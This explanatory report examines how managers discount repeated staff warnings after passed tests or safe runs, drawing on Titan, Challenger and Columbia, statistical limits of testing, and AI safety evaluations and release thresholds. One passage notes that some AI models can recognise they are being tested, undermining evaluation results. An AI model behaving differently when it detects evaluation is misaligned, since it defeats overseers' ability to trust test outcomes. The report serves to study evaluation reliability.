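# Staff warnings disregarded after a successful test: the evidence from safety research and from AI evaluations

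## What the pattern is and how to recognise it

Organisations that run spacecraft, hospitals, chemical plants and other hazardous systems depend on warnings from the people who work closest to the danger. Managers sometimes take such a warning less seriously because of a later success, such as a passed equipment test or ten flights in a row that returned safely. Accident researchers have described versions of this pattern since the 1970s, and several authors now look for it in companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

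The loss of the submersible Titan appears to be a recent example. Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). David Lochridge, a former director of marine operations at Titan's company, OceanGate, had raised concerns about its carbon-fibre hull. "I knew that hull would fail," he told a Coast Guard hearing, according to 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. In 2022, there was a loud bang as Titan came up at the end of Dive 80. WorldPorts' *Coast Guard investigation reveals OceanGate Titan tragedy was entirely preventable* quotes Coast Guard investigators as saying that the hull behaved differently after that dive, but the company's data analysis missed the change. Titan had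 surfaced safely, and Stockton Rush, the chief executive, decided that it had probably just shifted in its frame and ordered no further investigation before the next dive.

Five things have to be true before a case like this counts as an instance of the pattern:

1. A latent hazard exists, meaning a weakness already present in the system that has not yet caused harm.
2. People close to the hazard warn about it, more than once.
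3. A reassuring result arrives: a passed test, a run of successes, a good statistic, a completed repair or a favourable report.
4. Decision-makers give the warnings less weight because of that result.
5. Harm follows, or proof that the hazard was real.

The second element requires the warning to be repeated because a single remark in a meeting can get lost for ordinary reasons. The fifth includes warnings proved right without injury, so that an organisation isn't excluded just because it was lucky enough to find the crack during maintenance. But the fifth element also excludes every case in which managers set aside a warning that was wrong, so even many cases that meet all five elements cannot show how often setting a warning aside is a mistake.

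### Why the fourth element is the hardest to show

Titan fits most of the list if the safe return from Dive 80 counts as the reassuring result. It is harder to establish the causal link that the word "because" in the fourth element requires. Lochridge also testified that Rush "liked to do things on the cheap". Rush had designed and piloted the vessel as well as running the company, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*, so probably few people inside OceanGate could overrule him. Cost or rank might explain the missing investigation even if the safe return had no effect. To attribute it to the safe return, we would need evidence that Rush took worries about the hull seriously before Dive 80 and less seriously afterwards. The Coast Guard found that he ignored safety warnings, but that does not establish whether his attitude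 changed after the dive.

The most common rival explanation is production pressure, the influence of schedule, cost or competition on decisions about safety. A case in *Production Pressures*, on the US government patient safety website PSNet, shows that pressure to keep to an appointment list can affect such decisions without a successful test to reassure anyone. A clinic's anaesthesiologist called in sick, and staff pressed a colleague from the operating room to step in at the last minute for a session of electroconvulsive therapy. He made a mistake he had never made before, and the patient needed help to breathe for about half an hour.

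The British psychologist James Reason thought that production would usually win conflicts with safety, and *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) gives two grounds. First, resources spent on output have fairly certain results, while those spent on safety do not, at least in the short term, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Second, feedback on output is fast and clear, whereas feedback on safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive. Decision-makers may also shield themselves from bad news by blaming careless operators and listing the safety devices already in place. This use of a reassuring list is close to the fourth element, but in Reason's account the manager already wants to avoid the bad news before turning to the list.

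Warnings can also be disregarded for reasons other than a successful test. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how people at Enron misread signals that seemed to fit what the organisation already believed, how people at Barings Bank noticed the signals and did not act, and how nobody involved in the Firestone tyre recall had enough of the information to see the whole problem. Only the Enron explanation leaves obvious room for a reassuring result to have played a part. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, lists fourteen underlying conditions that stop organisations learning from incidents. They include complacency, but also denial, fear of liability and self-censorship, any of which could leave a warning unheeded.

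Evidence for the fourth element therefore has to separate the effect of the test result from other possible explanations. The best evidence would be a record of the same people treating the same warning differently before and after the result, with the deadline and budget unchanged. Real organisations rarely leave such a record. The next best evidence is a decision-maker citing the result at the time as the reason for going ahead, but this is weaker than it seems, because someone who badly wants to keep a schedule will cite any good news available.

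Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, list production pressure and "false assurance from prior success" as distinct mechanisms, but the two may not be cleanly separable. In their account, pressure moves the burden of proof onto whoever is urging caution, and each uneventful success then makes that burden harder to meet. If that is right, a useful question in any given case is whether the decision would have been the same without the reassuring result, even with the schedule just as tight.

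### Incubation periods and latent conditions

The British sociologist Barry Turner named the long build-up before a disaster the "incubation period". His 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, which drew on the reports of public inquiries, divided a disaster into six stages. At first people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up unnoticed. A precipitating event then exposes them, the disaster sets in, rescuers improvise, and finally people revise their beliefs. Turner's reasons why the events go unnoticed include the disregard of complaints from outsiders and a reluctance to fear the worst, which leads people to play down a danger as it emerges. "Incubation" is often used more loosely than he defined it. In passages quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, he limited it to contradictory events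 that people miss or misperceive, and thought that an incident caused only by a poor response to a recognised warning was more likely to be an "accident" than a disaster. His definition therefore covers managers who misread a warning because of a good test result, but not those who fully understand it and press on to save money. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to a seven-week period at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

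Reason's latent conditions are, roughly, the things that incubate. In 1990 he called them latent failures: decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and breach the system's defences. He compared them to pathogens resident in a body and contrasted them with active failures, which are operators' errors that do immediate damage. In *Human error* (2000), he used the term "latent conditions" and pointed out that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. The same article contains his well-known picture of a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually requires the holes in many slices to line up. Mostly they don't, so a badly weakened system can run for years without an accident. This helps produce what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called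 the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a design or rule because earlier departures did no visible harm.

Reason also cited an industry body's analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes. He reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions made higher in the organisation. On this view, frontline staff largely inherit hazards that other people created, so their warnings are often about someone else's decision, and that alone might make them unwelcome.

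In 1990 he acknowledged that the pathogen idea was "far from being a workable theory". He wrote that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only after a particular accident had shown them where to look. Repeated warnings matter here because they are evidence that somebody had found the hazard before the accident.

### Near misses and two biases

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but did not, at least partly by chance. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) describes a nurse giving one patient's pills to the other patient in a shared hospital room. The second patient sees that the pills are not his, does not take them and tells the nurse. A confused patient might have swallowed them. The ward's manager could accurately file this under "errors that we catch" or "errors that reach the patient", so one reader may find the near miss reassuring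 while another takes it as a warning.

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one account, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the two versions were otherwise identical. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The sample is small, but the same students rated both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer, which would tend to shrink the effect.

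Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If someone judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision was flawed. Outcomes across a series of similar decisions also give information about the odds. A manager can therefore rationally take some comfort from ten good flights, though how much is a question of probability.

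Hindsight bias, which people often confuse with outcome bias, makes an event seem more foreseeable after it has happened than it was before. It distorts people's estimates of the odds, whereas outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the odds, as with the heart operation. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of experiments first published in 1975, found that people who had learned how an event ended judged that ending more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

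Before an accident, outcome bias makes the decision to carry on look better than it is, because carrying on has worked so far. After an accident, the same bias makes the managers who made that decision look worse, and hindsight bias makes the warnings seem clearer than they were to anyone reading them among hundreds of other memos. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge that they lacked. The written record also overrepresents decisions that turned out badly because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a decision that turned out well.

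### What an AI safety evaluation is

Engineers can calculate much of how a bridge will behave from its drawings, but the developers of a large AI model train it on enormous amounts of data and largely have to try it out to learn what it will do. An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and people use the results to decide on safeguards, further training or release. In a test of capability, the testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network and push it to get as far as it can. In a test of tendencies, they give it an opportunity to deceive its users or get round a restriction, and see whether it takes it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published principles that call for realistic estimates of performance, which can mean measuring a model's best case, and for evaluators to explain their methods and uncertainties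 so that others can repeat the work.

Government institutes and independent groups run some evaluations, but developers run many of those used to decide whether to release a model. Barkett and colleagues object that the same companies define the tests, conduct them and enforce the results.

Written company policies show most clearly what depends on a test result. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could not release a model that reached a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risks. At a higher threshold, "Critical", it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. Test results can affect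 training as well as release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and overhauled its controls as its models reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

The most obvious reassuring result in this field is a model staying below a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats this as one of several inputs to a risk assessment, which also include outside research, consultation with experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Barkett and colleagues argue that in practice people treat a passed evaluation followed by an uneventful release as validating both the model and the test. They argue largely by analogy with three industrial disasters, so this is more a hypothesis about AI companies than a finding.

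Frontline staff in an AI company are the people who see directly what a model does. They include the researchers who design and run evaluations, the "red-teamers" who attack a model to find its faults, the engineers who operate the training runs and the test computers, and the staff who monitor a model once it is in use. Outside evaluators with access to an unreleased model also belong in this group. These roles do not quite match Reason's front-line operators, who were train drivers, pilots and control-room crews. An evaluator, unlike a train driver, more or less writes the safety certificate. The person who reports that a model stayed below the threshold may also have noticed something odd in the transcripts, and both observations then have to reach the people who decide on release.

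## What a passed test can and cannot show

Managers can use probability theory to calculate fairly exactly how much ten safe flights should reassure them. The flights can offer a lot of reassurance about common failures, but usually very little about rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how bad the system could be and still plausibly produce such a run, we look for the failure rate at which the run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

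(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the probability of no failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read of operations with a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples of more than 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

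The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger took off in January 1986. At 95 per cent confidence, that record could rule out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight. A shuttle with a 1 in 10 risk of losing its crew on each flight would still have had an 8 per cent chance of such a record. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, estimates of this risk within NASA, the US space agency, ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The record had a 79 per cent chance if the risk was 1 in 100 and almost 100 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000, so it gave hardly any reason to prefer the lower estimate.

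Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to bound a failure rate at one in 10,000 (Kaur's exact figure is 29,956). The largest of the eight AI test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 would have an 81 per cent chance of giving none in a test of that size. Kaur also argues that such tests are not worthless. A model that misbehaved on 1 per cent of prompts would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean run on 520 prompts, so a clean run is strong evidence against a problem that common.

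Small tests can mislead in both directions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills that fails any skill with one or more safety aborts in 100 attempts. A skill with a true abort rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of passing. Another skill, placing a phone on a stand, failed the exam, but a retest on 300 new layouts suggested that the failure was probably due to chance.

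Whether an upper limit is low enough depends on a tolerance that somebody has to choose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false positives in 20 trials, which gave an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-positive rate. It counted this as confirmation of safety because it had set the tolerance at 20 per cent in advance. The same limit would be alarming for a crewed spacecraft. Readers can't work out a limit without knowing the number of trials, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an audit of AI developers' published results, treats a reported 0 per cent without a denominator as uninterpretable.

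### The same system under the same conditions

All of this assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Twenty-four flights in mild weather would bound the risk only for a twenty-fifth in mild weather, and a run of successful dives is weak evidence that a submersible is safe if its hull has since cracked. Kaur shows more generally that, without some further assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. A threat to that link specific to AI is that some models can recognise that they are being tested.

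The trials also have to be independent. Tests often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test provides only as much evidence as about 29 per cent of that number of independent prompts would.

Repairs raise a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. So the count of clean trials should more or less start again after a repair, just when managers may feel they have dealt with the problem.

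### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for some time, t₀, without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. The chance that the program then survives for a further time t is

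t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000. To get even odds on a billion hours, testers would have to watch the program run without a failure for a billion hours, which would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years if they ran 1,000 copies at once.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Total testing time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, which leaves testers searching for rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems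 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

Other kinds of evidence only partly close the gap. A company might argue that its development method has always worked. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh project still has about an 8 per cent chance of failure, even if the projects are alike.

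Anyone who is very confident, after a feasible amount of testing, that a system will almost never fail must have been very confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only a thousand hours. That observer essentially has to believe in those odds from the start. Strong prior beliefs can be legitimate, but in their view they need a scientific foundation, which the test does not supply.

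Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and on the money available. Some practitioners they respected rejected the whole approach because they thought that putting probabilities on design faults invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists anyway and that probability is the natural language for arguing about it.

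### Weighing a pass against a warning

The rule of three does not use prior belief. Its figure of 12 per cent for the shuttle is a pessimistic bound, not a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information from the start, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides a way to do this, and both warnings and test results can be used as evidence.

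In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 200 contain a serious hazard, so the risk for any one of them is 20 per cent. A hazardous system passes the safety test 40 per cent of the time and a safe one 95 per cent, so 80 hazardous systems and 760 safe ones pass. It is rational for a manager whose system has passed to take some reassurance, because the risk has fallen to 80/840, or about 9.5 per cent.

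Now an engineer warns about the hazard. Suppose that engineers give such warnings three times as often when the hazard is real as when it isn't, whatever the test result. The 80 hazardous systems then count for three times as much, 240 against 760 safe ones, and the risk rises to 24 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent the manager started with. The order makes no difference, since if the engineer had spoken first, the risk would have risen to 43 per cent and the pass would have brought it down to the same 24. The warning is stronger evidence than the pass here, so the manager would be wrong to disregard it because the system passed. A warning is three times as likely when the hazard is real, while a pass is only about 2.4 times as likely when the system is safe.

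The result depends heavily on how often the test lets a hazardous system through:

| Hazardous systems that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a pass and a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the test cannot detect this hazard) | 20% | 43% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 24% |
| 5% (the test is aimed at this hazard) | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Passing a test is not evidence that a hazard is absent if the test cannot detect that hazard. The standard pull test for the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles was close to this case. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) describes a study of the tiles that she began for NASA after the Challenger accident. Technicians told her that they had found a few very poorly glued tiles during maintenance. Such tiles could pass the pull test, but a large piece of debris, or perhaps even strong vibration, could still knock them off.

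How low the risk must be before going ahead depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the standard rule that if releasing a hazardous system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the odds that it is hazardous should be no higher than 1 to 100. None of the six figures in the table is that low, so a passed test can be good evidence without changing the right decision.

### When it is rational to discount a warning

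The last row of the table is the clearest case for discounting a warning. If the engineer says that a seal leaks under pressure and a competent team then tests that seal under that pressure, a pass should remove most of the worry. Kaur's figures show how much it matters that a test targets the suspected fault. Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time on a safe one. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a one-in-1,000 harm. But testers have to know how often their method catches the fault, and Kaur recommends that they first try it on a system known to have the fault. AI laboratories routinely build models suitable for this, Kaur writes, but almost none report the result.

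Frequent false alarms also weaken a warning. If an engineer objects to 90 per cent of hazardous systems and 80 per cent of safe ones, an objection after a passed test raises the probability that the system is hazardous only from 9.5 to about 11 per cent. Paté-Cornell notes that false alerts also make people lose confidence in an alarm and respond less to the next one. However, managers have to be careful about which warnings they count as false. If a fault destroys one flight in 100, an engineer who correctly warned of it before every flight would seem to have been wrong 99 times.

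Several warnings may provide no more evidence than one. If three engineers reached the same conclusion from separate evidence, and each warning was as strong as the one in the example, the risk after a pass would be about 74 per cent. If all three were repeating what one colleague told them, or if one engineer sent the same memo three times, the risk would stay at 24 per cent. Repetition makes a warning less likely to get lost, but it adds little to the probability that the warning is right.

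### What a near miss is evidence of

A near miss is harder to interpret than a passed test because it is evidence both that something dangerous happened and that something stopped it from doing harm. The forum post *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* (Grilo, 2024) separates the two by calculating the risk of disaster as the chance that a dangerous episode occurs multiplied by the chance that such an episode ends in disaster. Near misses raise the first estimate and lower the second.

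Grilo's formula can be applied to 20 flights without a disaster, starting from even odds that a flight has a dangerous episode and even odds that such an episode ends in disaster. With no near misses, it gives a 4.5 per cent chance of a dangerous episode on the next flight and a 50 per cent chance that such an episode would end in disaster, for a total risk of 2.3 per cent. With ten near misses, the first figure rises to 50 per cent and the second falls to about 8 per cent. The total estimated risk is then 4.2 per cent, nearly double, even though every near miss ended well.

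Whether a harmless event is reassuring depends on what people knew beforehand. If engineers already knew how often debris hits a spacecraft, each harmless hit is evidence only about the defences, and should reassure them a little. If they thought debris never hit it, the first hit is mostly bad news. What prevented the harm also matters. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes skilled pilots who reported almost losing control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. Their recovery was evidence of their skill, but the distance was supposed to protect them, and it had failed. The reports did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

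Where accidents are rare, near misses may be the best data available. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from near misses. *The fair reward problem* (2019) explains that nuclear engineers can also measure how close each event came to an accident, because they have detailed models of each plant. They calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong, and treat a higher probability as a nearer miss.

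The choice of which events to count can change a risk estimate, as it did for the space shuttle's tiles. Paté-Cornell's original study used data from the first 33 flights and took weakly glued tiles as the warning sign. It put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA apparently thought this too high because several flights had since returned without losing a tile, so it asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor instead counted tiles lost in flight. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, and the calculated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then the shuttle lost two more tiles, and the figure went back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell was defending her own work, but the statistics support her, since one loss in 68 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

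## The inquiries into Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts to faults that its engineers had known about for years. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of foam had damaged its left wing during the launch sixteen days earlier. Before each accident, engineers raised concerns, and managers could point to a long run of safe flights. Both official inquiries published much of the paperwork behind the decisions, so readers can check fairly closely what reassured the managers, and when.

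### How eroded seals became acceptable

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Burning gas was not supposed to damage either ring, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring by up to 0.053 inches.

Before every launch NASA held a flight readiness review, a series of meetings that started with the project's managers and ended at headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, examined these meetings flight by flight. Nobody mentioned the 1981 damage in them until March 1984, after flight 10 had brought back two more eroded rings. Within a week, the briefings included the concept of "acceptable" erosion. The justification was a calculation that gas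 could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed at three times the pressure inside the motor.

| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Description in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (November 1981) | Primary ring eroded by 0.053 inches | None until 1984 |
| 10 (February 1984) | Rings eroded in two joints | "Acceptable" |
| 12 (August 1984) | More erosion, and the first soot behind a primary ring | "Allowable" |
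| 15 (January 1985) | The worst leak of gas past the rings so far, on the coldest launch so far | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17 (April 1985) | Primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches, backup ring also eroded | "Closed" |
| 20 (August 1985) | Primary ring eroded in two places | "Within experience base" |
| 23 (November 1985) | Rings eroded in two joints | No anomalies, at the headquarters review |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, was the first to call the ring erosion "allowable", on 19 September 1984. In late June 1985, inspectors found damage from Flight 17 that should have ended the use of that word. The worst ring had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas had then damaged the backup ring. On 2 July, Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed, citing a higher-pressure leak check and a new argument for accepting some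 erosion of the backup ring as well.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, drew the opposite conclusion from the same ring. In a memo of 31 July 1985 to the company's vice-president for engineering, he wrote that everyone had been wrong to accept flying without fear of failure while they looked for a fix. The damage on flight 17 was in the joint at the rocket's nozzle. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between two booster sections, it would be a toss-up whether the joint held, and people would die if it didn't. He asked for a dedicated team to work on the problem.

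The Commission reported that 11 of the 15 flights from flight 10 to flight 24 came back with eroded O-rings. Erosion had become usual on safe flights, which made it hard to present as an emergency.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier flight. The coldest until then had been flight 15, with O-rings at a calculated 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to wait until it was at least that warm. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared the two accidents, 34 people at three sites discussed this by telephone from 8.45 to 11.15 on the evening before the launch. NASA had never reopened a readiness review so late.

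Mulloy repeatedly challenged the engineers' case by restating Thiokol's own reasons for approving earlier flights. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves and withdrew the recommendation to wait, against their engineers' advice.

Boisjoly said afterwards that he had no data to quantify his worry and only knew that such cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol had already concluded in its February 1985 briefings that low temperatures made ring damage more likely, and engineers realised that year that they needed proper measurements. But the work got low priority, because the erosion was within past experience, the backup ring had survived, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. The engineers therefore lacked the numbers that managers now expected, partly because of the earlier reassurance.

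That night engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe. The Board called this a reversal of the burden of proof.

### Feynman's objection

Feynman, who sat on the Commission, disputed the officials' defense of the rings in his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion on flight 15 went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge. A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. But if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design didn't allow for any cracks. The rings weren't designed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others,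 so there was no good reason to rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but Feynman pointed out that it was only a curve fitted to data from a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the value the curve gave.

Feynman also found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of other rockets was much closer to the engineers' figure. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

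Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300, an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100, and management again at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at the company that made the engines estimated it at 1 in 10,000, so people who worked close to the hardware were not always pessimistic.

Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. Under the original rule, NASA could approve a blade for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without trouble. Officials ended up with a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found a crack. They then stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, which made cracking a maintenance problem under the rules instead of a safety problem. Feynman allowed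 that this might be correct, but asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough to keep the blade from breaking during a mission.

### Foam before Columbia's last flight

The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. The original specification required that no debris from the tank endanger the shuttle, yet Columbia came back from the first shuttle flight, in 1981, with so much debris damage that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Cameras caught foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. According to the Board, as shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to see foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights.

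The biggest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a block shaped by hand where the tank joined the shuttle. The ramp shed foam on about 10 per cent of the flights the Board could check. After the first known case, in 1983, officials marked the problem as resolved once workers had repaired the tiles, although the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam. After another case in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted risk", while a second said that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers came to use the two descriptions almost interchangeably, although the first means that there is a danger and the second that there is none.

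On 7 October 2002, during shuttle mission STS-112, a piece of bipod foam about a foot long hit one of the boosters and left a dent three inches deep. The photo analysts recommended classing this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classed every earlier bipod foam loss they knew of this way, but this time they refused and asked for a study instead. The study's due date slipped until after Columbia's flight.

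At a readiness review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to keep flying. He noted in his slides that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which bipod foam was known to have come off. He also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. By the rule of three, 112 flights without dangerous damage could rule out only a risk above about 2.7 per cent per flight, and three harmless bipod losses were almost no evidence that the next would be harmless. The managers present insisted on the words "accepted risk" and approved the flight.

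### The refused images and the damage analysis

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its left wing about 82 seconds later. Engineers asked through three separate channels for images from military telescopes or satellites, which might have shown the damage. The Board's reconstruction gives a date for each step, and often a time.

| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 January | Photo analysts notice the strike and make the first request. That afternoon, before any analysis, managers record a low level of concern. |
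| 21 January | Engineers who are analysing the damage make two more requests. |
| 22 January, 8.30 a.m. | NASA cancels the military's preparations. |
| 23 January | Mission Control tells the crew that there is "absolutely no concern for entry". |
| 24 January, 7 a.m. | The engineers present their damage analysis. An hour later, senior managers hear a summary. |
| 29 January | A headquarters official accepts a new offer of images, but only as a low priority. |

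The main refusal therefore came two days before the reassuring analysis and cannot have resulted from it. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and had the preparations stopped after they said no. She did not ask the engineers doing the analysis, and later said she hadn't known they wanted images. According to notes the Board obtained, she also said that nothing could be done about any damage and that the programme didn't want to spend the resources. The Board later had NASA work out plans for a rescue by another shuttle and a repair in orbit, and thought that such a plan might have saved the crew.

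But managers had plenty of other reassurance by then. The October review had approved flying with foam loss one flight earlier, and a respected tile expert had been telling managers that any damage would be a maintenance matter. He was not an expert on the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam had made the hole.

The engineers' analysis was weaker than it sounded. They used a formula called Crater, which had been tested only against debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the full thickness of a tile. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. A similar formula for the carbon panels, based on tests with ice, predicted that anything hitting them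 at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one scenario the foam hit at 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that the panel would hold because foam is lighter than ice.

The engineers stressed the uncertainties when they presented their work. The summary for senior managers also mentioned uncertainty, but it left out the charts and the assumptions, and nobody asked a technical question. Ham checked that the damage was not a safety issue and would only mean repairs after landing, and the meeting moved on.

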